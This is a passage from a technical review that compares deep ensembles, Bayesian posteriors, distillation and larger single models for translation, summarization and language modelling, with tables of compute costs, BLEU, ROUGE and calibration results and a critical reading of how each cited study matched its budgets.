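Most of the posteriors take only 5–23% more compute to fit than one ordinary run. Prediction time varies much more. Compared with a single model, predicting with four draws takes 2.79 times as long for Bayesian LoRA and 6.3 times as long for BLoB, so the number of draws is a poor guide to prediction time. BLoB with four draws adds more time per query than a deep ensemble of three.

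Bayesian LoRA can also run without sampling. Merging the average adapter into the pretrained weights makes it exactly as fast as a plain adapter. This suits a system that needs uncertainty estimates for only some of its queries.

Some of these ratios need care. The deep ensemble's tripled memory applies if all three members train at the same time. Memory stays close to that of training one member if the adapters share the pretrained model or train one after another. The training time for dropout is surprisingly high, since dropout normally needs only one pass per training step, like any other network. Lin and colleagues measured BLoB's compute with four draws but its accuracy and calibration with ten, so the quality they report took more compute than the 6.3 in the table.

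### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble, the teacher. The ensemble then no longer has to run for each query. If training the student takes compute $S$, and the student costs the same per query as one member, the total is

$$C_{\text{distilled}} = MT + S + Qc$$

The student uses $(M-1)c$ less compute per query than the ensemble, so distillation reduces total compute once $Q$ exceeds $S/((M-1)c)$. It moves compute from decoding to training and keeps the benefits of several models if the student can learn to reproduce the ensemble's behavior.

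In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) tested this on translation. They trained ensembles of five models, using 4.5 million sentence pairs for English-to-German and 58 million for English-to-Russian. Training time is relative to that of one model. The students in the table learned only the average of the ensemble's next-token probabilities.

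| | Training time, German | BLEU, German | Training time, Russian | BLEU, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 25.85 | 1.0 | 26.28 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.0 | 26.72 | 5.0 | 26.81 |
| Student of the deep ensemble | 5.9 | 26.70 | – | – |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1.5 | 26.54 | 1.5 | 26.42 |
| Student of the snapshot ensemble | 1.9 | 27.02 | 2.1 | 26.73 |

The student of the German deep ensemble translated as well as its teacher, and training it took as much compute as 0.9 training runs. By the formula, training and running the student takes less compute than running the ensemble when $Q$ exceeds about $0.23\,T/c$. The students of the snapshot ensembles did slightly better than their teachers, and they came close to the deep ensemble or passed it with two training runs instead of five. For a heavily used translator, they are a better use of compute than any of the ensembles.

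A student like this gives only one distribution per token, so it can't show how much the ensemble members disagreed. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) says distilling only the average into a single small network doesn't work well for this reason, and discusses training a group of students instead.

Fathullah and colleagues keep a single student but make it predict how the members vary:

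1. Run all the members on the same text and record their raw scores for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Subtract a constant from each member's scores, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.
3. Train the student to output two numbers per vocabulary token, the centre and the width of a Laplace distribution over the members' scores. (This is a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and long tails, unrelated to the Laplace approximation.)
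4. To translate, use only the centres. To measure uncertainty, draw several sets of scores and compute the mutual information between them, as if each set came from a different member.

Drawing the scores takes little compute because the network runs only once. The output layer grows, so the German student has 77.8 million weights instead of 60.9 million. An earlier approach modelled the members' probabilities instead of their raw scores, but it is hard to train with large vocabularies because the many improbable tokens dominate the gradients.

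They tested the students on detecting unfamiliar text, using disagreement as the score. As before, 50 is no better than guessing.

| English-to-German models | Medical summaries | Reddit comments | Wikipedia articles on Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 61.9 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 62.6 | 63.1 | 47.4 |
| Laplace student | 73.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 |
| Deep ensemble, with Laplace distributions fitted to its scores | 72.1 | 56.1 | 55.4 |

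It would be surprising if the student estimated uncertainty better than the ensemble it learned from, and the last row suggests that part of its gain comes from how the uncertainty was computed. When Fathullah and colleagues fitted the same kind of distribution directly to the ensemble's scores, the ensemble caught up on the medical text and did best on the Wikipedia articles, but got worse on Reddit. A comparison between a student and its teacher should therefore use the same uncertainty formula for both.

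Similar methods exist for classification. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) train one classifier to predict a range of probabilities for each class instead of a single probability. The width of the range represents the uncertainty.

The distillation step can also take a lot of compute. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, prove how many examples are enough when several next-token predictors, trained on bootstrap samples, vote on each token. The number of predictors grows with the logarithm of the output length. For outputs of 100 tokens and a 5% chance of failure, their algorithm uses 12 predictors, so each token takes 12 times as much compute as with one.

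They also show that on the order of $n \log(nL)$ unlabelled prompts are enough to distill the vote into a single predictor, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ the output length. For 100,000 examples and 100 tokens, that is roughly 1.6 million prompts before constant factors. If the 12 predictors answer every prompt, they generate about 19 million outputs before the student answers its first query. The theorem assumes that some predictor reproduces every training output exactly, which isn't true of translation, where a sentence can have several good outputs. It also covers only errors, not uncertainty.

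For large language models, it may be enough to distill the uncertainty and keep the original model for generating text. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, start from the method of Zhang and colleagues, which runs several randomly perturbed copies of a model and measures their disagreement. Park, Yeom and colleagues replace three copies of an 8-billion-weight model with six small models of 1 or 3 billion weights each. Each small model learns from a separate part of the large model's generated answers, which keeps the small models different from each other. One pass of a distilled 8-billion-weight model then corrects for the difference between the small models and the large one.

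If compute per token is proportional to the number of weights, the three copies use 24 units. Six models of 1 billion weights plus one pass of the large model use 14, or 0.58 times as much. With 3 billion weights each, the total is 26, or 1.08 times as much, so the six models save no compute. Park and colleagues also report 0.75 for the six 3-billion-weight models. That figure matches 18 divided by 24, which leaves out the large model's pass.

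On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the disagreement score identified wrong answers about equally well with all three setups, at 78.2 for the three perturbed copies, 78.4 for the 3-billion-weight models and 77.8 for the 1-billion-weight models. Six 3-billion-weight models without distillation did as well, at 78.5. Distillation improved calibration and brought the models' scores closer to those of the perturbed copies, but the compute it used did not make the scores better at identifying wrong answers.

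Park and colleagues call the extra compute at query time negligible because many systems already run small models to speed up generation. A system that runs one such model would still need five more, and all six have to be trained first.

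## Experiments that compare the two in translation and summarization

Daheim and colleagues compared the two approaches on generated text. They took four draws from a Gaussian posterior and four independently trained models, and combined each group using the same decoding methods.

The posterior group and the deep ensemble are both trained with IVON, a variational optimizer. The single-model baseline is the mean of one learned Gaussian over the weights. The posterior group is four random draws from that Gaussian, and the deep ensemble is the means of four IVON runs with different random seeds. Because both groups use the same optimizer, a difference between them should come from how their members were made.

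The results for the single model and the posterior are averages over four runs. An ensemble uses all four runs, so each of its scores comes from a single group of models. No standard errors are reported for these comparisons, so a difference of a few tenths of a BLEU point is hard to interpret.

| Task | Training examples | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| WMT14, English to German | 3.9 million | 261 million |
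| IWSLT14, German to English | 160,000 | 39 million |
| AfroMT, English to Bemba | 275,000 | 126 million |
| AfroMT, English to Rundi | 253,000 | 126 million |
| IWSLT17, English to German | 206,000 | 0.9 million |
| WMT18, Turkish to English | 206,000 | 0.9 million |
| XSUM, one-sentence summaries of news articles | 102,000 | 0.9 million |
| SAMSum, summaries of chats | 14,700 | 0.9 million |
| E2E, descriptions of restaurants | 33,500 | 0.9 million |
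| STS-B, similarity of two sentences | 5,700 | 0.9 million |

They trained the first four models from scratch. For the other six tasks they trained a LoRA adapter on Gemma-2B, a pretrained language model with 2.5 billion weights.

### Translators trained from scratch

The table gives BLEU scores when the members pool their candidates. Each of the four members generates ten candidates and the single model generates 40, so both approaches use the same amount of generation and the same number of utility evaluations.

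| Candidates from | Members | WMT14 | IWSLT14 | Bemba | Rundi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | One model | 27.53 | 36.07 | 19.70 | 26.67 |
| Beam search | Four posterior draws | 27.52 | 35.78 | 19.46 | 26.38 |
| Beam search | Four independent models | 28.99 | 38.30 | 21.28 | 28.19 |
| Sampling | One model | 24.30 | 34.53 | 18.63 | 25.58 |
| Sampling | Four posterior draws | 24.31 | 34.59 | 18.58 | 25.80 |
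| Sampling | Four independent models | 24.70 | 36.03 | 19.71 | 26.52 |

With beam search, the ensemble gained between 1.5 and 2.2 BLEU over the single model on every task. The posterior draws gained nothing, and on three tasks they scored 0.2 to 0.3 BLEU lower than the single model. Scores from COMET, a network trained to predict human ratings, followed the same pattern. On IWSLT14 they were 76.76 for the single model, 76.55 for the posterior draws and 78.01 for the ensemble.

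The small losses probably come from the draws being too similar. A beam of 40 returns 40 different translations, but if four nearly identical models each return their ten most probable translations, the pool contains much the same ten four times.

The ensemble still scores higher with token-level averaging. With beam search, it scored 28.98 on WMT14 and 38.56 on IWSLT14, while the posterior draws scored 27.75 and 35.94. The 27.75 is the posterior's best result on WMT14, about 0.2 above the single model, with no gain in COMET.

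The evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty about the weights matters more when there is little training data. The largest gain from an ensemble was on IWSLT14, which has the smallest training set of the four. But the gains on Bemba and Rundi were about the same as on WMT14, which has at least 14 times as many sentence pairs. The draws from one Gaussian did not help on any of the small datasets.

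How candidates were generated mattered as much as the number of models. On IWSLT14, Bemba and Rundi, the ensemble with sampled candidates did about as well as a single model with beam search (on Bemba, 19.71 against 19.70). On WMT14, the ensemble did almost three points worse. A user who decodes by sampling could therefore get a similar or larger improvement by switching to beam search instead of training three more models.

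### Fine-tuned adapters

The posterior did much better with adapters. The table again uses pooled candidates, 40 for each method (20 for XSUM). ROUGE-1 counts the words that a text shares with a human reference. The last column is the error in predicting a similarity score, so lower is better. The first row is a single adapter trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer.

| Members | IWSLT17, BLEU | WMT18, BLEU | XSUM, ROUGE-1 | SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | E2E, ROUGE-1 | STS-B, error |
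|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, AdamW | 19.93 | 14.75 | 33.63 | 46.47 | 67.88 | 0.330 |
| One model, IVON mean | 19.73 | 15.27 | 33.04 | 46.17 | 68.74 | 0.284 |
| Four posterior draws | 20.89 | 15.66 | 33.39 | 46.40 | 69.36 | 0.271 |
| Four independent adapters | 21.24 | 15.63 | 33.37 | 46.71 | 69.56 | 0.269 |

On IWSLT17, the draws gained 1.16 BLEU over the IVON mean and the ensemble gained 1.51, so the posterior achieved about three-quarters of the ensemble's improvement with a quarter of the training. On WMT18 the two were level. COMET on IWSLT17 was 76.60 for the mean, 77.42 for the draws and 77.94 for the ensemble. Using an earlier study of score differences, Daheim and colleagues estimate a greater than 85% chance that human raters would judge the combined systems better than the single model.

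The summarization results are weaker. On XSUM, a single adapter trained with AdamW had a higher ROUGE-1 than either group. On SAMSum, which has only 819 test chats, its score fell between the two. The combined models beat the IVON mean, but on XSUM part of that gain only makes up for IVON scoring lower than AdamW.

They also measured invented facts with FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a summary agrees with its article. On XSUM, the FactCC scores were 27.50 for AdamW, 23.56 for the IVON mean, 26.07 for the pooled draws and 27.40 for the pooled ensemble. The ensemble with separate scoring scored much higher, at 32.86. However, it generated 40 candidates where the single model generated 20, and its ROUGE-1 was only 33.10, so this is weak evidence that ensembles reduce factual errors.

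The posterior improved translation without extra training or extra candidates, but the tuning was less even. The paper reports adjusting $\lambda$ after training but describes no similar search over the single model's sampling temperature. The IWSLT17 candidates were also generated by sampling. For the translators trained from scratch, beam search improved a single model by 1.1 to 3.2 BLEU over sampling, about as much as the posterior draws gained here or more. It is therefore unclear whether the draws would still help a single adapter whose candidates came from a well-tuned method.

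Results from classification also suggest that ensembles lose some of their advantage after fine-tuning. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues tested many approximate posteriors on data that differed from the training set. Ensembles usually helped, but they failed on large language models fine-tuned to classify text. In that setting, a variational posterior over the last layer was much more accurate than the other methods, and SWAG had the best calibration.

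Cong and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also tested their Bayesian adapters, described earlier, on questions with a fixed list of options. This is classification rather than text generation, so the results can show that a posterior improves confidence estimates, but not whether it leads to better translations than an ensemble of adapters.

### Where the budgets differ

Daheim and colleagues say they match the number of utility evaluations and use no more beams than the baseline. Both are true of pooling, but separate scoring and token-level averaging each take 80 member passes in the experiments with models trained from scratch, as counted earlier. The single model with the same number of utility evaluations takes 40 passes in the comparison with separate scoring and 20 in the comparison with token-level averaging.

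How much this matters depends on how much a single model gains from more candidates. The table shows the change in BLEU when one model generates 40 candidates instead of 20.

| Candidates from | WMT14 | IWSLT14 | Bemba | Rundi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sampling | +0.93 | +0.84 | +0.37 | +0.61 |

Extra candidates add almost nothing with beam search, so the mismatch can't explain the ensembles' gain of 1.5 points or more. Pooling, which has no mismatch, gives nearly the same gain as token-level averaging.

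With sampling the mismatch can explain a lot. The ensemble with token-level averaging scored 23.95 on WMT14, better than one model with 20 candidates (23.37) but worse than one model with 40 (24.30). The larger single model run still used only half as many passes as the ensemble. It was also slightly ahead on Rundi and almost level on IWSLT14, and only on Bemba did the ensemble keep a clear lead. (The 40 candidates do take four times as many utility evaluations.)

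Separate scoring has a similar problem. With sampled candidates, the ensemble led the single model with 40 candidates by 0.37 on WMT14 and 0.28 on Rundi. Both leads are less than half of what the single model gained by going from 20 to 40 candidates, so it might well have caught up with 80, but nobody ran that baseline.

The same issue affects their claim about hallucinations. They measure these with LaBSE, a network that compares the meaning of the source and the translation, where higher scores are better. For the translators trained from scratch, they compare a single model with 20 candidates to pooled methods with 40. With sampling, the posterior draws raised LaBSE on WMT14 from 86.97 to 87.36, but the single model may have improved just as much with 40 candidates, as its BLEU did. With beam search, the posterior draws scored 88.42, the single model 88.46 and the ensemble 88.68. The ensemble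 also raised LaBSE on IWSLT14 from 86.44 to 87.16, so it plausibly reduces hallucinations, but it is doubtful that the Gaussian posterior does.

In their decoding times, given earlier, separate scoring took only about 1% longer than the single model but generated twice as many candidates, so the single model should have been allowed 80 candidates too. The timings cover only posterior draws of a fine-tuned adapter, not deep ensembles, token-level averaging or the translators trained from scratch.

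The difference in training compute is larger and can't be corrected in the same way. An IWSLT14 or AfroMT model trains in one to three hours on one GPU, so an ensemble of four takes four to twelve hours. A WMT14 model takes more than two days. The ensemble's gain of 1.46 BLEU on WMT14 therefore required at least six additional GPU-days, and the experiment includes no way for the single model to use that extra compute.

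Even with these caveats, four independently trained translators beat both one model and four draws from its posterior at equal decoding compute. This holds on four language pairs and with both ways of generating candidates, and it appears in at least one measure besides BLEU. For translators trained from scratch, draws from a Gaussian gave no reliable gain over a single model with the same number of candidates. For adapters in translation, the draws gave a real gain at the same training and decoding compute, subject to the doubt about tuning. The experiments don't show that an ensemble is the best use of four training runs.

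### Diversity, temperature and snapshots

To find out why the posterior works better with adapters, Daheim and colleagues plotted translation quality against the diversity of each group, measured by how much its members' translations differed. More diverse groups translated better. Draws of adapters were also more diverse than draws of full translation models, which fits the results above.

They then tried two ways of getting more diversity from a single training run. One is to lower $\lambda$ at decoding time, as described earlier, which changes the posterior's width and could improve the translations. For the main tables above, they drew models from the posterior without changing its width, apart from the fixed adjustment for adapters.

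The other method is a snapshot ensemble, which combines the best checkpoint of one run with three others chosen at random from those saved after at least ten passes over the training data. This ensemble could also beat models drawn from one Gaussian.

Diversity and quality are correlated across a few methods, but more diversity does not always improve quality, because widening a Gaussian posterior too far makes each sampled model worse.

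On IWSLT14, larger deep ensembles generally translated better, while adding posterior draws helped less reliably. With beam search, more draws made no difference. With sampling, token-level averaging kept improving up to 32 draws, but separate scoring stopped improving at four. Using 32 draws requires 32 passes for every candidate. Larger hypothesis sets also gave strong gains with sampling, so it may be better to use the extra passes to process more candidates with one model.

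### Deciding when not to translate

Daheim and colleagues tested on IWSLT14 whether the similarity scores can identify sentences that the system should refuse to translate. They ranked the sentences by score, discarded the lowest-ranked ones and measured translation quality on the rest.

Scoring by the total similarity among all candidates worked slightly better than scoring by the similarity of the chosen translation to the other candidates.

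Sampled candidates gave a useful ranking with every method, including the single model. Combining models improved the ranking, and combining independently trained models improved it most. With beam search, the single model's ranking failed completely, probably because a beam contains many near-copies of one translation whether that translation is good or bad. Widening the Gaussian helped in this case, and separate scoring with an ensemble helped much more.

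Token-level averaging was sometimes unreliable with beam search, but the beam sizes were also uneven here. It used a beam of 10, while the single model used 40 and separate scoring used 20 for each of four members. Having only 10 candidates per sentence may explain some of its unreliability.

Beam search produced better translations from these models, but sampling made bad translations easier to detect. A system that needs both could generate one set of candidates with each method, though this would require more decoding.

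### Combining different language models

The same methods can combine models that share only the task. Daheim and colleagues prompted several public language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, without further training, and pooled ten samples from each. On IWSLT17, BLEU rose from 24.59 with one model to 26.66 with two and 29.12 with three. The third model added more than the second, which is unusual for an ensemble.

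This comparison is much less controlled than the others. The 24.59 is the average score of the individual models, not the score of the best one. Each individual model used ten candidates and 100 utility evaluations, while the three models together used 30 candidates and 900 evaluations. The authors also chose the models for each task after looking at their outputs, and left out one that sometimes answered in Czech when asked for English. The experiment isn't evidence for deep ensembles or for posteriors, because the models differ in design and training data.

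### Earlier comparisons with dropout

Before variational methods worked well on large models, comparisons in language tasks mostly used Monte Carlo dropout as the posterior. In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-base, an encoder-decoder with 220 million weights, on three summarization datasets. XSUM has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, CNN/DailyMail has longer summaries that copy much of their wording from the article, and Reddit TIFU has informal stories summarized by the people who wrote them.

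The experiment compared ten dropout patterns of one model with ten separately fine-tuned models. Both methods used token-level averaging and a beam size of three. The table gives three of the measures.

| Measure | Members | XSUM | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | One model | 40.83 | 41.19 | 26.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | Ten dropout patterns | 40.31 | 40.68 | 24.27 |
| ROUGE-1 | Ten models | 41.51 | 41.20 | 26.65 |
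| Calibration error, whole summary (thousandths) | One model | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Calibration error, whole summary (thousandths) | Ten dropout patterns | 1.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Calibration error, whole summary (thousandths) | Ten models | 1.89 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Chance of ranking a good summary above a bad one (%) | One model | 73.2 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| Chance of ranking a good summary above a bad one (%) | Ten dropout patterns | 75.1 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
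| Chance of ranking a good summary above a bad one (%) | Ten models | 73.9 | 60.0 | 64.1 |

The ensemble produced slightly better summaries on XSUM and Reddit and made no difference on CNN/DailyMail. Dropout produced worse summaries than a single model on all three datasets, which conflicts with the paper's overall conclusion that probabilistic methods consistently improve quality. The paper does warn against dropout on difficult data such as Reddit.

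Dropout scores better on calibration, but the measure is an odd choice for summaries. It compares the probability of a whole summary with how often that summary matches the reference word for word. Exact matches are very rare, so a model scores well mostly by assigning low probabilities, and averaging over dropout patterns lowers them.

The last three rows are more informative. They show whether the model gave a higher probability per token to good summaries, defined as those with a ROUGE-1 above 40. Dropout did best on all three datasets. With ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, the ensemble was ahead of dropout on Reddit, so the ranking there depends on the definition of "good".

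A third method, which needs only one training run, replaces the model's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. This makes predictions less certain for inputs far from the training data. On CNN/DailyMail, the single model scored 41.76 ROUGE-1, higher than the ensemble of ten ordinary models. An ensemble of ten of these Gaussian process models had the best results in the study, scoring 42.14 on XSUM and 41.99 on CNN/DailyMail.

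Zablotskaia and colleagues gave dropout and the ensemble the same number of inference passes, but they didn't match training, since the ensemble took ten fine-tuning runs. The single model used one inference pass instead of ten. Most figures come from one evaluation run. The plain ensemble gained at most 0.7 ROUGE-1, so a single model with a larger beam or more tuning could plausibly have closed the gap.

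On XSUM, their 220-million-weight baseline scored 40.83 ROUGE-1 with a narrow beam, while the 2.5-billion-weight model that Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned with adapters scored between 33 and 34 with every method. The two studies differ in training data and decoding, and may compute ROUGE differently. Even so, the seven-point gap suggests that the adapters were far from the best summarizers available, and small differences between weak systems may not carry over to strong ones.

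In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) compared dropout with ensembles on a related task. Their models were versions of COMET, which scores translations instead of producing them. They scored each translation with several versions, fitted a Gaussian to the scores to get an interval for the true quality, and corrected the width of the intervals on held-out data.

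One version used 100 dropout patterns and the other used an ensemble of five trained models. The ensemble's average score correlated better with human ratings for all nine language pairs, for example 0.729 against 0.691 for English–Czech. Neither method was consistently better calibrated. Dropout did better at predicting how much editing a translation needed on all four language pairs, with 0.765 against 0.703 for English–German.

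That second result is probably due more to the quality of the ensemble members than to ensembling itself. The dropout runs used a published COMET model, which reached a correlation of 0.761 on its own, while the researchers trained the five ensemble members themselves. Averaging five models as good as the published one should not lower the correlation to 0.703, so the new models were probably worse individually.

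They recommend dropout because an ensemble requires training and tuning several models. But dropout needed 100 passes to score each translation, and the ensemble needed five. Suppose, as before, that training on one example takes three times as much compute as one scoring pass. Each ensemble member saw the training data twice, so training all five took as much compute as scoring the training set 30 times with a single model. Dropout uses 95 more passes per translation, so its total compute exceeds the ensemble's after scoring about a third as many translations as the training set contains. The recommendation therefore suits light use, but an ensemble is the better choice for a metric that many people run every day.

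### Samplers that beat ensembles on other tasks

Sommer and Rügamer, by contrast, argue that Markov chain sampling now beats deep ensembles even when the ensemble gets as much running time or more. Their main example is the airfoil regression described earlier, in which one chain matched an ensemble that took longer to train. That network has about 700 weights, far fewer than the 39 million in the smallest translation model above.

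They also list four larger experiments from other papers. Only two, both on image classification, have a deep ensemble as the baseline. In one, which used a vision transformer with 22 million weights, sampling improved the average log-probability of the correct label from −0.99 to −0.77, while accuracy was 77% for both methods. The baselines in the other two are a network whose weights were averaged along one training run and an ordinary fine-tuned language model.

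The two image experiments by Sommer and colleagues don't hold running time equal, because each chain starts from a trained network and sampling adds to the compute of the ensemble. For an image classifier with 11 million weights, sampling took about 10% longer than the training before it, so eight chains took as long as about 17 training runs. The eight chains beat an ensemble of eight, but the experiment didn't include an ensemble of 16. The chains also used 800 networks at prediction time, compared with eight for the ensemble.

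The same paper has one experiment on text, in which a small language model predicts Shakespeare's plays, rewritten in modern English, one character at a time. The table gives the model's perplexity (lower is better), with the paper's own sampler at its best step size. The running times in the last column are estimates based on the paper's report that sampling took about 2.6 times as long as ordinary training.

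| Members | Perplexity | Running time (ordinary training runs) |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model | 5.04 | 1 |
| One chain | 4.78 | 3.6 |
| Four trained models | 4.45 | 4 |
| Four chains | 4.30 | 14.4 |

One chain takes roughly as long as training four models, but the four models are clearly better, which is the opposite of the airfoil result. Four chains do better still, but they take as long as training about 14 models, and the experiment doesn't include an ensemble of that size. Step size also matters. With an older sampler, the largest of the four step sizes tested raised the perplexity of one chain to 22, while perplexity with the paper's own sampler stayed below 5.

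Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, and Sommer and colleagues didn't score the text that these models generate. Sommer and Rügamer say the benefit for open-ended generation is still unclear. They expect a larger benefit on tasks where a language model must choose among fixed answers or produce output in a strict format.

Prediction is the other obstacle, and they estimate that it takes up to 1,000 times the compute of a single network. If a translator generates 40 candidates per sentence, token-level averaging over a thousand weight samples would take 40,000 member passes. Pooling would avoid this by generating each candidate from a different sample, but the 40 candidates would then use at most 40 of the thousand samples.

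## Several models or one larger model for the same budget

A team with enough compute to train the same design four times could instead train one larger model, or a somewhat larger model on more text. Daheim and colleagues didn't test these alternatives in their translation experiments.

Decoding raises the same question. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a network with four times as many weights as one member takes about as much compute to decode as an ensemble of four. If the larger network translates better than the ensemble, the ensemble is a poor use of both the training and decoding budgets, even if it clearly beats each of its members.

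### Early comparisons on image classifiers

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can provide the benefits researchers had credited to ensembles. These included better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, which researchers had attributed to disagreement among the members.

To test this, they measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty then equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them, summed over the classes. For example, if one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each member has an uncertainty of 0.18, the variance is 0.32 and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5.

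One study trained five networks of each design, with ten designs on a ten-class image dataset and three on ImageNet. As expected, the members disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, they disagreed nearly as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

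They also compared an ensemble of four ordinary networks with one wider network that predicted about equally well. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The wider network and the ensemble mostly improved on the same images. The correlation between their gains over one ordinary network was 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones.

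This is evidence that a good enough single network can replace an ensemble, but it doesn't show that the single network takes less compute, because Abe and colleagues matched the two on quality rather than compute. They say that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on the budget. The result about disagreement doesn't hold everywhere. When Malinin and Gales gave French input to their English-to-German translators, disagreement detected it but total uncertainty didn't.

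Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, had already compared one wide network with several narrower ones that had the same total number of weights. They tuned weight decay and dropout for each network size and compared losses at each method's best temperature. On small images, several medium-sized networks beat one large network over a wide range of total sizes, including totals below the standard size of a single network.

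Their analysis of the loss suggests why. Let $\mu$ be the average probability that a member gives to the right answer for some input, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that probability between members. The expected loss of $n$ averaged members is then approximately

$$-\log \mu + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the second term is about 0.08 nats for one network and 0.02 for four. Splitting the weights reduces this term but usually lowers $\mu$, because smaller networks are worse individually. Splitting helps when the second term falls by more than the first rises. This is more likely with large networks, where extra width improves results little.

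Lobacheva and colleagues could also predict the best split fairly well after training only six networks of each size. In most cases, the predicted split was either the best one or one step away on their grid, with a negligible difference in loss.

The two studies are compatible because a single network can match an ensemble if it is large enough, but it may need more weights than the ensemble has in total. Both studies used image classifiers trained on a fixed dataset, whereas language model developers can often also use compute to train on more text.

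### Two ways to match the budget of a language model

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start from a standard formula for the loss of a language model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N, D) = E + aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no model can go below, and $a$, $b$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to experiments. The two exponents can differ, but here they are assumed to be equal. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$. If we raise $N$ by 1% and lower $D$ by 1%, the compute stays about the same, the size term falls by about $\alpha$% and the data term rises by about $\alpha$%. For a given compute, the loss is therefore lowest when the two terms are equal. This makes the best $D$ proportional to $N$, so doubling the size of a well-balanced model quadruples its training compute.

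Now take an ensemble of $M$ members, each with $N$ weights and trained on the same $D$ tokens. Its training compute is $M \times N \times D$, and there are two natural ways to give the same amount to one model. The same-data model has $MN$ weights and sees the same $D$ tokens. The more-data model has $\sqrt{M}\,N$ weights and sees $\sqrt{M}\,D$ tokens, which keeps size and data in balance. For four members, the options are:

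| | Weights | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 4 × $N$ | $D$ | 4$ND$ | 4$N$ |
| Same-data model | 4$N$ | $D$ | 4$ND$ | 4$N$ |
| More-data model | 2$N$ | 2$D$ | 4$ND$ | 2$N$ |

The model trained on more data should have the lower loss of the two single models because it is better balanced. It also takes half as much compute per token to decode as the ensemble, even though the two take equal compute to train. For a heavily used translator, this difference could matter more than the compute used in training.

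### When the ensemble wins

The ensemble's loss is the average loss of its members, $\bar L$, minus their spread. It therefore beats the larger model, whose loss is $L_{\text{big}}$, exactly when

$$\text{spread} > \bar L - L_{\text{big}}$$

The right side is the improvement from training one larger model instead of one member. The spread shrinks as a power of model size, as described earlier, so for $M$ members we can write it as $(1 - 1/M)\,kN^{-\gamma}$, where $k$ is another fitted constant. The improvement follows from the loss formula. For the same-data model only the size term changes, and for the more-data model both terms shrink by the factor $M^{-\alpha/2}$:

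$$\text{same data: } a\,(1 - M^{-\alpha})\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{more data: } 2a\,(1 - M^{-\alpha/2})\,N^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$, the improvement from a larger model shrinks faster than the spread does, so the ensemble eventually wins. Setting the two sides equal gives the member size at which this happens:

$$N^*_{\text{same}} = \left[\frac{a\,(1 - M^{-\alpha})}{k\,(1 - 1/M)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}, \qquad N^*_{\text{more}} = \left[\frac{2a\,(1 - M^{-\alpha/2})}{k\,(1 - 1/M)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}$$

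The second crossover is always at a larger size, since the more-data model is harder to beat.

These formulas are very sensitive to small errors. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, the exponents given earlier were 0.253 for the reducible loss and 0.162 for the spread. Their difference is 0.091, so the exponent outside the brackets is about 11. If the estimate of $a/k$ is 10% too high, the predicted crossover is almost three times too large.

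The floor is a further source of error, because changing it changes the fitted $a$ and $\alpha$. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues computed the crossovers over their plausible range of floors:

| Comparison | Models | Weights per member at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Two members against one same-data model | Pythia | 2.9 trillion to 1,600 trillion |
| Two members against one model with equal training compute | DataDecide (C4) | 20 billion to 750 billion |
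| Three members against two, same data | Pythia | 170 trillion to 980,000 trillion |
| Three members against two, equal training compute | DataDecide (C4) | 1.3 trillion to 620 trillion |

The ranges are wide even though they reflect only uncertainty about the floor, not errors in the other fits or the extrapolation. The extrapolation is long, since the largest models in the spread fits had 405 million weights for Pythia and 1.28 billion for DataDecide. We also can't tell from the Pythia and DataDecide rows which kind of single model is harder to beat, because the two families differ in data and training. If the true floor were low enough for the spread to shrink as fast as the reducible loss, there would be no crossover.

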